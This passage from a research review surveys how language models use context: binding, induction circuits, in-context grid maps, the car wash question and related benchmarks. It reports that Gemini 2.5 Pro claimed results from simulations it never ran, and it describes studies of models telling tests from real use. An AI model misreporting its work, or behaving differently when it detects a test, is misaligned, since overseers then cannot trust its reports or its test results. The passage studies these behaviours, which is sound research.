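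Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested how accurately language models update probabilities from evidence. They invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, told models exactly how each class affected the results, and asked for updated probabilities after every experiment. Without written reasoning, the models strayed far from the correct answer after a few experiments, and their success at identifying the protein fell at least 30% short of an ideal Bayesian's. With reasoning turned on, the newer models' errors nearly disappeared. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the output of simulations it had never run, but it came close to the ideal once it could execute code.

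These results neither refute nor confirm Xie and colleagues' account. The failures occurred when models had to state probabilities, which is a different task from predicting the next word, and a model that succeeds by writing out Bayes' rule and applying it isn't doing the implicit inference they had in mind. Bayes' rule seems to be a decent approximate description of how a model's predictions shift as cues accumulate, but it explains very little about what happens inside the network.

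### Binding facts and picking up tasks

Suppose a prompt gives the altitudes of a hut and a hotel, then asks about boiling water in the hut. Besides recognizing the altitudes in the text, the model has to connect each one with the right building, which researchers call *binding*.

*How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) proposed that the network attaches an abstract tag to each entity and the same tag to its attribute. The hut and "3,000 metres" might both get tag 1, and the hotel and "sea level" tag 2. To answer a question about the hut, the network finds the attribute with the hut's tag. Most later work held that the network instead finds the answer by its place in the list, such as "the second pair".

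Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found that this works only for short lists, and that models combine it with two other methods. To separate the three, they ran a model on two texts and copied part of its internal state from one run into the other. The original text states that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. In the second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. The researchers took the state at the last word of the second text and inserted it at the last word of the original. The model's new answer then depends on what that state contains:

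| Method | What the copied state contains | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | "the second pair" | jam |
| Lexical | "whatever goes with Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | a pointer to the word "pie" itself | pie |

Attention in these models runs only backwards, so the reflexive method is less redundant than it looks. When the network processes "Tim" in "Tim loves tea", it hasn't reached "tea" yet, so it can't store "tea" alongside "Tim". To answer "Who loves tea?", it needs some other way to get back to "Tim".

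In lists of 20 groups, each linking three items instead of two, the positional method dominated at the beginning and end. In the middle, its signal blurred across neighbouring groups, and it accounted for only about 20% of one model's behaviour. The pattern held across nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights. A simple model that combined all three methods matched the networks' predictions with 95% agreement. So a network may well retrieve the altitude of the tenth hut in a long list differently from the altitude of the first.

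Picking up a task from examples involves other mechanisms, and the best understood is a kind of copying. After A B C A B, a good guess for the next item is C. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains how two types of attention head (the units that perform attention in parallel) can produce that guess. A *previous-token head* adds to each position some information about the item before it, so the position of C shows that B came just before it. When B appears again, an *induction head* finds that position and raises the probability of C. The two heads together form an *induction circuit*.

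Models depend heavily on these circuits for some tasks. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the effect of switching off all the induction heads in three models that were predicting made-up sequences. The two smaller models then did no better than chance, and the third got much worse. Switching off the same number of other heads made little difference.

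A language model can't complete "France → Paris, Spain → Madrid, Japan →" by copying, because "Tokyo" isn't in the prompt. It has to infer the task from the examples and use its stored knowledge to find the answer. In 2023, two research groups found that they could extract a single list of numbers, called a *task vector*, from a model's processing of such examples. When they added this vector to the model's internal state on a new input, the model performed the task.

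*Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) traces how this information travels in Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model. The model first adds information from earlier examples, especially the one just before, to its internal states for each example. This information concerns the task and its kinds of input and output. The model then passes the information to the point where it makes its prediction. The paper identifies routes that account for at least 90% of the model's performance, although some tasks need more of these routes than others.

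### Words on a hidden grid

A task like naming capitals was already in the training data, so the examples only have to select it. Park, Lee and colleagues (*ICLR*, 2025) asked whether a model can also represent an arrangement that exists only in its input. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a 4-by-4 grid. They then generated a sequence of words by a random walk between neighbouring squares. The model, mainly Llama-3.1-8B, received only this sequence and had to predict a valid next word.

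After several hundred words, the model did this well. The researchers also averaged the model's internal states for each word and plotted the averages in two dimensions. With enough context, the plot looked like the grid. In another version, they arranged the words in a ring. In an early layer, "apple" and "orange" were close together, as one might expect of two fruits, but by layer 26 they were on opposite sides, matching their positions in the ring.

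To measure the match, Park and colleagues used a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

*E* = Σᵢⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ ‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖²

Here *h*ᵢ is the average internal state for word *i*, and *A*ᵢⱼ is 1 if words *i* and *j* are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The sum is small when neighbours have similar internal states. It reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise steeply. Park and colleagues took this as a sign that the model learns the layout before using it.

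Existing knowledge was harder to displace. When the researchers arranged the days of the week in a scrambled ring, the usual weekly order still dominated the model's internal states. The new ring appeared only in weaker dimensions, although the model eventually made good predictions from it.

A reply, *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, ICLR Blogposts, 2026), offers a much simpler explanation. Any two consecutive words in the walk are neighbours on the grid, so if "bird" followed "apple" earlier, predicting "bird" after the next "apple" is always correct. An induction circuit makes this prediction. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads, switching off the 32 strongest induction heads cut accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.40, and switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads cut it to 0.30. Switching off 32 random heads left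 accuracy at about 0.85.

The map may be a by-product of previous-token heads, which mix each word's internal state with that of the word before it, always a neighbour on the grid. Arditi took 16 random lists of numbers and added to each the average of its neighbours' lists. After this one step, plotting the lists showed the grid. In the real model, switching off the induction heads left the map intact but accuracy fell sharply, so the map isn't enough for good predictions. The by-product explanation doesn't account for why the grid becomes visible only much later in the walk, since previous-token heads operate from the start.

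In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that both sides are partly right. They gave the same model a mixture of walks on a grid and walks on a ring, and found both layouts in its internal states at once, in separate sets of dimensions. They then copied late internal states from a run on one layout into a run on the other. This shifted the model's predictions towards the first layout, even for pairs of neighbours that had never appeared in the second run.

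The copying experiment is weaker evidence than it first appears. The copied state came from a run of 1,400 words on the first layout, in which those pairs had almost certainly appeared, and a state so close to the output may largely consist of the next-word prediction. Another of their tests provides stronger evidence. They computed the average difference between the model's internal states on the two layouts and added it to new ring runs. This recovered about 45% of the shift towards the grid, while random and scrambled differences had almost no effect. Some general information about the layout therefore seems to influence predictions, although it had much less effect on specific pairs that hadn't appeared in the context.

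### Can the model use the map?

Lepori and colleagues tested whether models can use such a map for anything besides continuing the walk. They studied four open models, three from Google's Gemma 3 family plus OLMo 2 13B, on grids and lines of 16 or 25 words.

They checked for the map using Dirichlet energy and *distance correlation*. They divided the Dirichlet energy by its total over all pairs of words so that a general shrinking of distances wouldn't be mistaken for learning. Distance correlation compares the distance between two words' internal states with the number of steps between them in the layout. For example, opposite corners of a 4-by-4 grid are six steps apart, so their internal states should be far apart. With enough context, the models generally formed good maps by these measures.

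The first test introduced a short delay. In one version, the walk formed the beginning of the model's own reply, so the model only had to continue it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and a few formatting tokens came between its last word and the model's answer. The models reliably gave a valid neighbour in the first version but struggled in the second, even with longer walks, although their maps were about equally good in both.

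We would expect this if the models relied on induction circuits. Such a circuit looks up what followed the current word earlier in the input, and after the formatting tokens the current word is no longer on the grid.

The second test was the rule-learning task mentioned earlier, with "one square down" as well as "two squares down". Accuracy on the 4-by-4 grid was roughly 40% for both rules, but a model could get about a third of the answers right without learning either rule. For the one-square rule, a model that named any neighbour it had seen in the walk would be right 33.3% of the time. That strategy fails for the two-square rule, because the walk never shows the answer next to the query. But only eight pairs of squares fit that rule, and the prompt gives six of them as examples. Those examples use 12 of the 16 words and the query is another, so a model that picked any of the three remaining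 words would also be right a third of the time.

The models did much better when given the coordinates. Lepori and colleagues also tried prompts that showed several completed rounds of the task, in case the models had not connected the walk with the examples, but performance stayed poor.

They then tested four commercial reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro and GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, with walks of 1,500 words. Some did fairly well on lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. The two Gemini models scored almost perfectly when given the coordinates, so most of their errors must have come from working out the layout and using it. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they often but not always mentioned a grid of the right size, which was all the lenient marking required. Telling the models the grid's size and that the rule mapped positions to positions raised their scores,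 but not to full marks.

Restricting written reasoning generally made Gemini 2.5 Pro do worse, but Flash sometimes did much better without it. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

Lepori and colleagues call a representation *deployable* in a given context if it causally affects the model's response, and *inert* if it doesn't. A map that is deployable for one task can therefore be inert for another. They describe the maps in the open models as largely inert because the models encoded the layout but mostly failed at tasks that depended on it.

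They inferred this from failure and didn't alter the maps to check whether the answers changed. Park and colleagues did a preliminary check of that kind and found that interfering with the map's main dimensions reduced accuracy on the original walk. But those dimensions presumably also encode which word is which, so the result doesn't show that the model uses the grid's layout. If Arditi is right, the map may contribute little to the model's predictions even when they are correct.

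A network can evidently respond to context in ways that a particular measure of its representations doesn't detect, so the absence of a readable map wouldn't settle whether it represents the situation. In *Context-Sensitive Semantic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Giallanza and Campbell found that leading models judged the same item differently in different contexts, as people do, although the models' embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for pieces of text) showed no such sensitivity.

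### Telling a test from real use

The situations that matter in practice are often harder to define than artificial grids. One abstract feature of a model's situation is whether its input comes from a test or from someone who needs the answer. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 transcripts for *EvalDetectBench*, 413 from tests and 333 from real conversations and coding sessions. They gave the transcripts to twelve models and asked questions such as whether the interaction served a practical purpose or measured the model's performance. Because models responded differently to different wordings, the researchers used a fifth of the transcripts to choose up to five questions for each model.

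Each transcript's score was the share of questions on which the model answered "test". The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen test transcript scored higher than a randomly chosen real one, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect discrimination would give 1. The models' results ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). In each commercial family, the newest model did best.

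Some of this may come from shortcuts. In a separate comparison of real transcripts, which AI model wrote the replies explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, though it has nothing to do with whether a conversation is real. All the judges rated the transcripts with replies by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most authentic. The test transcripts also included a higher share of short question-and-answer exchanges and a lower share of coding sessions than the real ones. Still, the models were clearly picking up something that isn't contained in any single word of the input.

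A model that can tell a test from real use when asked may not register the difference unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) looked for this distinction in the internal states of six open models. The researchers built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that told the model it was talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator, then applied it to ordinary chat requests and questions from standard tests. At the best layer, the probe separated the two with a score above 0.7 in every model, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's responses to test questions gave no sign that it had recognised a test. When the researchers pushed the internal states of some of the models towards the "evaluator" side, those models' responses mentioned being tested more often, so this information can at least affect what they write.

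## Unstated conditions: the car wash question

A model can infer a good deal about its situation and still give advice that ignores it. In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether he should walk or drive. All four told him to walk, which would have left the car at home. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) identifies the assistants as Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral.

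Answering the question correctly takes no expert knowledge. It is difficult because it gives a distance, which suggests walking, but omits the deciding condition that the car has to be at the car wash. This is a small instance of the qualification problem, with one missing condition instead of an endless list.

The wrong answers are unlikely to come from ignorance of how car washes work. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a 100-metre version of the question 20 times in February 2026, and it never recommended driving. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, the model corrected itself 95% of the time. The follow-up question strongly hints at the right answer, but a model that didn't know how car washes work could hardly have used the hint.

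Opper, a company that offers access to many models through one service, put the question to 53 of them in the same month. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, reports that 11 chose driving on the first attempt, but only five did so in all ten attempts of a second round. Those five were Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three Google models (Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite). Another 15 models varied from one attempt to the next, and 33 chose walking every time. Of 10,000 people who had to pick one of the two answers, 71.5% picked driving, a rate that only seven of the models beat.

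In *The Carwash Test, Part II*, the blogger chorrocks tried some newer models on 3 May 2026 with a slightly different wording. With reasoning mode off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer, word for word. With reasoning mode on, all but GPT-5.4 answered correctly. Claude Opus 4.7 also passed, while Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus failed in each of its three modes. These were single attempts in consumer apps, so any one result could be a fluke, but reasoning mode seems to have mattered for the GPT models.

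### Asking the question twice

Even the answer "drive" is weak evidence that a model has accounted for the car. Perplexity's Sonar Pro chose driving in four of Wunderlich's ten attempts, but its stated reason was that producing the food needed to fuel the walk causes more pollution than such a short drive. A model might also have learned to recommend driving for this sort of question, perhaps from the many online discussions of this example.

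*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by asking each question in two versions. The hidden condition applies in the original, and the other version changes one fact so that it no longer does, for example by sending the person to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that takes the car into account should switch from driving to walking, while one that tends to recommend driving regardless will do so both times.

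They call the size of this switch *selectivity*:

*S* = *p*A − *p*R

Here *p*A is the probability that the model chooses the action the condition requires (driving) when the condition applies, and *p*R is the probability that it chooses the same action after the researchers remove the condition. A perfect model scores 1 − 0 = 1. A model that always chooses driving scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that always chooses walking scores 0 − 0 = 0. The program that reports 100 °C as the boiling point at every altitude would also score 0.

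Accuracy on the original questions is just *p*A. A fairer figure is the average of the accuracies on the two versions, which works out as (1 + *S*)/2. Subtracting one from the other gives the amount by which the original questions flatter a model:

*p*A − (1 + *S*)/2 = ½ [*p*R − (1 − *p*A)]

The expression in square brackets is the rate at which the model applies a condition that isn't there, minus the rate at which it misses one that is. If the first rate is higher, testing the model only on the original questions will make it look better than it is.

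### How distance competes with the purpose of the trip

Before building a large benchmark, Li and colleagues examined the car wash question closely in seven open models, five from the Qwen family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family. With open models, researchers can read off the exact probability of each answer. They computed a score:

*s* = ln *p*(walk) − ln *p*(drive)

A positive score means the model favours walking. The distance varied in 14 steps from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, once for the car wash and once for a trip to get coffee.

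For coffee, the score should start positive and turn negative as the distance grows. For the car wash, it should be negative throughout, because no distance makes it sensible to leave the car behind. If the need for the car determined the decision, the car wash curve would be flat across distances.

In all seven models, the car wash curve instead had much the same shape as the coffee curve, but was lower. At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B scored 8.4 for coffee and 4.9 for the car wash, so the odds in favour of walking were about 4,400 to 1 for coffee and about 130 to 1 for the car wash. The purpose of the trip had a large effect on the odds, but not nearly enough to change the answer. The model switched to driving at 2 kilometres for the car wash and at 5 kilometres for coffee.

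GPT-OSS-120B was the only model to prefer driving in all six phrasings of the 100-metre question, but possibly not for the right reason. Its car wash curve also fell with distance. It only slightly preferred walking even when the coffee was 10 metres away (a score of 0.9, or about 2.5 to 1), so a fairly small shift was enough to make it prefer driving. Its answers alone would suggest that it was the one model that understood the question. In Wunderlich's survey, which used a different set-up, it chose driving once in ten attempts.

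Li and colleagues summarise this as the condition shifting the decision without governing it. The correlation between the two curves was at least 0.80 in every model, and the same held when they replaced the car wash with a petrol station or a tyre shop. But correlation doesn't measure how steep a curve is, and the shift wasn't always constant. In Qwen3-8B, the gap between the curves was 8.8 at 10 metres but averaged 4.9 overall, so the condition flattened the curve somewhat.

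A bigger limitation is that the models had to answer at once, without writing out any reasoning, and a model that reasons first may weigh things differently. A shift can also be enough for a model to answer correctly. When the researchers varied the price at a cheaper shop that couldn't provide the service, five of six models chose correctly at every price, although the curves still rose and fell together.

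### Scores on matched pairs

To find out how widespread the problem is, Li and colleagues wrote 500 prompts, called the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB). The prompts involve five kinds of hidden condition. Something, like the car, must be present at the destination. The method must be adequate for the job, which rules out carrying a sofa home on foot. A precondition must be met, such as having four working tyres before driving off. The business must offer the service, and it must be open.

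The researchers tested 14 models on HOB earlier in 2026. When a hidden condition applied, the models were right 84.2% of the time on average, but only 61.5% when the condition was about presence. For 19 of the scenarios, they also wrote versions with a stronger or weaker misleading cue. Accuracy rose from 70.0% with the strongest cue to 84.3% with the weakest, as expected from the distance curves.

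HOB is poorly suited to measuring selectivity because the versions without the condition often differ from the originals in other ways too. Li and colleagues therefore built CORE-100, a set of 100 closely matched pairs. In one pair, the only change is from "couch" to "lamp", which a person can carry. Five people judged each version. The researchers kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed on the best action in each version and the best action differed between the two versions.

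In July 2026 ten models answered every question seven times, choosing between two labelled options. These are some of the results:

| July 2026 | *p*A | *p*R | Selectivity *S* |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |

GPT-5.4's score is easy to work out by hand. On the original versions, it chose the action that the condition required 91.6% of the time. On the versions without the condition, it was right 69.4% of the time, so it took the unnecessary action in the other 30.6%:

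*S* = 0.916 − 0.306 = 0.610

Its average accuracy over the two versions is (1 + 0.610)/2, or 80.5%, about 11 points below its accuracy on the originals alone.

All ten models applied absent conditions more often than they missed real ones, so the original questions alone overstated how well every model judged when a condition applied. Claude Opus 4.6 answered every original question correctly but ranked fourth in selectivity, because it still chose the cautious option in 18% of its answers after the reason for caution was removed. DeepSeek V4 Pro's narrow lead over the human raters doesn't mean much. Its score's uncertainty range is 0.82 to 0.92, and the human score is inflated because the researchers used the same people's judgements to select the questions.

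Selectivity is meant to detect whether a decision depends on the situation, so it gives no credit to a policy of always driving. A cautious assistant that follows this policy may still be more useful, because its mistakes are arguably less serious. Someone who drives 50 metres to buy a gift card still gets the gift card, while someone who walks there to wash a car has wasted the trip.

The conditions that models missed were usually about presence. Pooled over all ten models, *p*A was 0.73 for presence and between 0.92 and 1.00 for the other four kinds. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres fitted, models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average. GPT-5.4 got 47% of the presence questions right and made no mistakes on the originals of any other kind.

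Li and colleagues' conclusion that frontier models haven't solved the car wash problem is true of only some of them. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes on the original presence questions, and DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 got 96% right. Li and colleagues acknowledge that training on discussions of the famous question could explain some of this success. Developers have released stronger models since July 2026, so these scores are more useful for deciding how to test models than for judging the current state of the art.

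Stating the condition helped the models that tended to miss it. Adding a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry" raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 points more than adding an irrelevant clause about the couch's fabric. Stating the condition made little difference for the models that rarely missed conditions.

Automatic grading can go wrong in the same way as the answers. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 grading notes that described the original condition and had it mark a sample of responses. It marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the altered questions as wrong, because it applied a condition that no longer held. It made no mistakes when the notes contained only the question, the correct answer and the response.

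### Noticing the problem and carrying on

In CORE-100, one of the two options always works. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote requests that nobody could carry out. Their benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 of them, with four kinds of trap:

- Missing prerequisite: a worker has to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel.
- Environmental mismatch: an expedition wants to navigate by compass in a powerful magnetic field.
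- Temporal or physiological violation: a student plans to study the day after tomorrow to improve the result of an exam that is already over.
- Rule mismatch: a shopper wants to pay a supermarket with tokens from an amusement park.

The requests contain about six numbers on average, which can lead a model to start calculating. In the funnel request, the user gives the distance, the load, the walking speed and the price per trip, and asks how many trips the job will take. To pass, a model has to point out that the sand will drain out of the funnel, and it must not then give a plan anyway.

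In results from July 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding the trap 54.8% of the time. GPT-5.5 scored 45.5%, and eight of the 12 models scored below 30%. The models did worse on requests that contained more numbers.

These figures don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because Wu and colleagues selected requests that made models fail. They tried out drafts on four strong models, rewrote the ones that a model handled correctly, and kept the ones that it got wrong. All four, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, were also among the 12 models in the final test. The selection therefore probably lowered their scores more than those of the other models, which makes the ranking hard to interpret as well.

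Models often noticed that a request rested on an impossible premise but went along with it anyway. When Wu and colleagues took such cases from four models and asked about the premise on its own, without the numbers or the task, the models correctly rejected it in 90% to 97% of cases. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the relevant common sense but that the task's framing suppresses it. This resembles the inert representations in the grid experiments, although here the evidence comes only from what the models wrote.

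The conclusion goes further than this experiment supports. The researchers selected cases in which the model had already shown that it recognized the problem, so it is unsurprising that it did so again when asked. They didn't test whether the models could recognize the problem in cases where they had never raised it. And since every premise was impossible, a model that answered "not feasible" to everything would have scored 100%. Jo's follow-up question is better evidence for the car wash case, because most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's first answers gave no sign that it had recognized the problem.

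DeepSeek V4 Pro came first on CORE-100 but tenth of 12 on SaliTrap, with 14.4%. These results are compatible because CORE-100 gives the model the right action as one of two options, whereas in SaliTrap it has to raise the objection unprompted and refuse the user's request. DeepSeek V4 Pro spotted the trap but complied in another 33.2% of cases, so it recognised the problem in nearly half of the requests. Much of its low score thus reflects a tendency to comply despite recognising the problem. SaliTrap also has no matching set of feasible requests, so it can't measure selectivity.

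### Can better prompts fix it?

If models already have the knowledge, a prompt that makes them use it might be enough. Jo tested this with STAR, a method for answering job interview questions that has the speaker go through the situation, task, action and result in turn. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in February 2026, with 20 attempts under each set of instructions:

| Instructions | Recommended driving |
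|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Act as an expert adviser | 0% |
| Adviser, plus facts about the user and the parked car | 30% |
| Adviser, plus STAR | 85% |
| Adviser, plus STAR and the facts | 95% |
| All of these, plus further background | 100% |

Telling the model that the car was in the driveway helped much less than telling it how to organise its answer. Jo's explanation centres on the "task" step. In all 17 successful attempts with STAR alone, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash or something similar, while in the three failures it described it in terms of the person. A language model's later words depend on its earlier ones, so once it has written that the car needs to get there, driving is the natural conclusion.

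The remedy worked much less well inside a longer prompt. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, repeated the test in March 2026 on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the short STAR prompt, the model answered correctly in all 100 attempts. When Jo placed the same STAR instructions inside the prompt of a real product, an interview coach with more than 60 lines of instructions, accuracy fell to 0% with one user profile and 30% with another.

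Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which push the model to give its conclusion before reasoning. In one separate trial, the model first recommended walking. It then went through the STAR steps, identified that the car had to be at the car wash, and ended by recommending driving.

That example may not be typical. In the condition that scored 0%, none of the 20 answers mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, so the model never reached the right conclusion, even late. The long prompt also included instructions to play a job candidate and keep most answers to 30 to 60 words, which Jo didn't test separately. The experiment, which covered one question and one family of models, shows that a prompt can stop working when surrounded by other instructions, but not which instructions caused the failure.

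Wu and colleagues had some success with a simpler instruction, to check first whether the task is physically possible. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score on SaliTrap from 13.4% in a fresh run to 42.5%, and GLM-5.1's from 25.9% to 57.4%. Without feasible requests for comparison, it is unclear how much of the gain came from better judgement and how much from a greater readiness to object.

Li and colleagues checked for this in July 2026. They asked four models to think step by step, to list the necessary conditions, or to break the goal down into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations of model and instruction improved selectivity by a statistically reliable amount. DeepSeek R1 had a small gain of 0.041 when asked to break down the goal, the instruction most like Jo's "task" step.

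Listing the conditions made GPT-5.4 slightly worse. Its accuracy on the original questions barely changed, even though it was missing about half of the presence conditions, and it applied absent conditions about 5 percentage points more often. A fourth instruction, to imagine that the most prominent thing in the question was unavailable, did far more harm. DeepSeek R1 applied absent conditions in an extra 31% of its answers, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to 0.53. Its accuracy on the original questions hardly changed, so a test that used only those questions would have missed the harm.

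But extra caution doesn't explain every gain from prompting. On HOB, the instruction to list conditions improved GPT-5.4's results both when the condition applied and when it didn't. Li and colleagues can't say why the benefit disappeared on CORE-100, since the two benchmarks differ in wording, answer format and scoring. Jo's STAR prompt hasn't been given the paired test. Its 100 correct answers out of 100 would be more convincing if the same model, with the same prompt, had also recommended walking to the car wash to buy a gift card.

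## Supplied text that adds to, contradicts or exceeds what was learned

The car wash question leaves out the fact that should decide it, but in practice people often give a model many facts by pasting in a contract, a product manual or a description of their circumstances. This text may fit what the model learned in training or contradict it. Sometimes neither the text nor what the model learned contains the answer.

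### Text that fits what the model knows

A model given a clear description of a familiar kind of situation only has to act accordingly. In *A Framework for Context Enrichment and Selective Robustness in LLM Social Agents*, Greiche, Rabbany and Puelma Touzel (2026) tested this by having models play the emergency-supply manager of Hospital A. The manager can transfer a batch of supplies to Hospital B or keep it, and Hospital B's manager has the same choice. Each hospital gets 3 points if both transfer and 1 if both keep. If only one transfers, it gets nothing and the other gets 5.

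One sentence in the prompt specifies whether a shared regional arrangement covers both hospitals' supplies or each hospital has its own. The points are the same either way, but the researchers expected more transfers under the shared arrangement. They also presented the same facts as plain prose, reworded prose, bullet points and a table.

This gave them two measures. *Surface sensitivity* is the average change in the probability of transferring when another form replaces the plain prose. *World responsiveness* is the probability of transferring under the shared arrangement minus the probability under separate ones. This is the same kind of difference as selectivity in the car wash tests. A good agent needs both low surface sensitivity and clear responsiveness, since a model that always transfers has no surface sensitivity but does not respond to the situation.

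With only the one sentence to go on, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was erratic. Under separate arrangements, its probability of transferring was 15% with the plain prose and 81% with the reworded prose, although the rewording merely turned the sentence from active to passive. Greiche and colleagues then tried adding four different blocks of three sentences each. These are the results in percentage points for Sol and a related model, GPT-5.6 Terra:

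| Added text | Sol: surface sensitivity | Sol: world responsiveness | Terra: surface sensitivity | Terra: world responsiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1 | 33.9 | 19.8 | 38.6 |
| Office record-keeping | 14.2 | 6.7 | 15.4 | 23.7 |
| General facts about the manager's job | 27.9 | 51.1 | 30.6 | −2.1 |
| How the supply procedure applies to this decision | 3.7 | 85.9 | 13.2 | 57.2 |
| The same, with following the procedure as a duty | 3.9 | 92.0 | 15.0 | 77.1 |

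The effect of the extra text depended on its content. Replacing general facts about the job with a description of how the procedure applied cut Sol's surface sensitivity from 27.9 to 3.7 points and raised its responsiveness from 51.1 to 85.9.

Sol was stable partly because its probability of transferring under separate arrangements was at most 0.1% in all four forms, which left almost no room for variation. But under the shared arrangement, where there was room, the description still reduced surface sensitivity from 52 points to 7. Terra was less consistent. Under separate arrangements, with the procedure as a duty, its probability of transferring was 90% after the reworded prose and under 1% after the other three forms.

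It's less clear why the description worked. The added sentences also repeat whether the hospitals share a system, so they may make that fact harder to miss, as Greiche and colleagues acknowledge. They tested one decision and two models from the same family, with reasoning turned off, and no independent raters checked that the four forms meant the same thing. Sol also helped draft the prompts, which may have given it an advantage.

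An answer that responds to the supplied text can also be wrong. Keeping the supplies earns a hospital more points whatever the other hospital does, so a manager who cared only about points would keep them under both arrangements. Greiche and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, and people might respond to the shared arrangement less strongly than Sol did.

### Text that contradicts stored knowledge

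If a country lowers its speed limit after a model's training has ended, the model's weights still encode the old limit. Pasting the new law into the input is an easy way to correct outdated knowledge, but it works only if the text influences the output more than what the model learned. The text shouldn't always override that learned knowledge, because it may contain a misprint or be older than the training data.

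Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed a way to measure how strongly a text affects an answer. Their *persuasion score* is:

ψ(*c*) = Σₐ *p*(*a* | *c*, *q*) × ln [*p*(*a* | *c*, *q*) / *p*(*a* | *q*)]

Here *q* is the question, *c* is the text placed before it, and the sum runs over the possible answers *a*. The formula compares the model's answer probabilities after *c* with *p*(*a* | *q*), its average probabilities across all the texts under consideration. A text that makes no difference scores 0. The average score over all the texts is the question's *susceptibility*, which measures how easily text can sway the model's answer.

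Suppose the question is which language is official in some country, and there are two equally common notes, one naming German and one naming Tagalog. For an invented country, a model might give a probability of 95% to whichever language the note names. Each language then averages 50%, and the Tagalog note scores:

0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.50) + 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.50) ≈ 0.49

For Austria, the model might give Tagalog 19% after the Tagalog note and 1% after the German one, an average of 10%. The Tagalog note now scores much less:

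0.19 × ln(0.19 / 0.10) + 0.81 × ln(0.81 / 0.90) ≈ 0.04

Averaged over the two notes, susceptibility is 0.49 for the invented country and 0.05 for Austria.

Du and colleagues applied their measures to Pythia, a family of fairly small open models, using 122 question topics and a mixture of real and invented names. In the model they examined most closely, real names were significantly less susceptible than the invented ones for 73 of the 122 topics with open-ended questions. Susceptibility also tended to be lower when a name and its answer often appeared close together in the training data, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). If the pattern holds more widely, the most written-about laws will be the hardest to update by supplying a new text. The Pythia models were not trained as assistants, so current chat models may behave differently.

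The persuasion score counts any change in the model's answer, including a switch from German to French after a note claiming that Austria's official language is Tagalog. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced a *targeted* score, which measures how far a text moves the model's answer probabilities towards a chosen target. This score still does not measure whether the model should have moved. If a user asks the model to pretend that the claim about Tagalog is true, the model should answer accordingly, but it should not do so just because the claim appears on a web page.

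### Learning new rules from a document

Learning a whole body of rules from a document is a much larger task than replacing one fact. For *CL-bench*, Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had experts write 500 sets of material containing knowledge that models were unlikely to have met in training. Some of it is fictional, such as the complete legal system of an invented country. Some alters real material, such as a mathematical definition or a historical event, and the rest covers obscure or very recent subjects. Without this material, models had only their stored knowledge and solved less than 1% of the 1,899 tasks.

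With the material in the input, ten leading models from 2025 solved an average of 17.2% of the tasks. GPT-5.1 solved the most, at 23.7%, and its successor GPT-5.2 solved 18.1%.

These scores look worse than they are, because an answer counts as correct only if it meets every criterion, and each task has about 17 on average. A model that met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only 24% of the tasks (0.92¹⁷ ≈ 0.24). A model can therefore score low even if it has learned most of what the document contains. Requiring every criterion may still be the right standard for a legal or safety procedure, where leaving out one step can make the rest useless.

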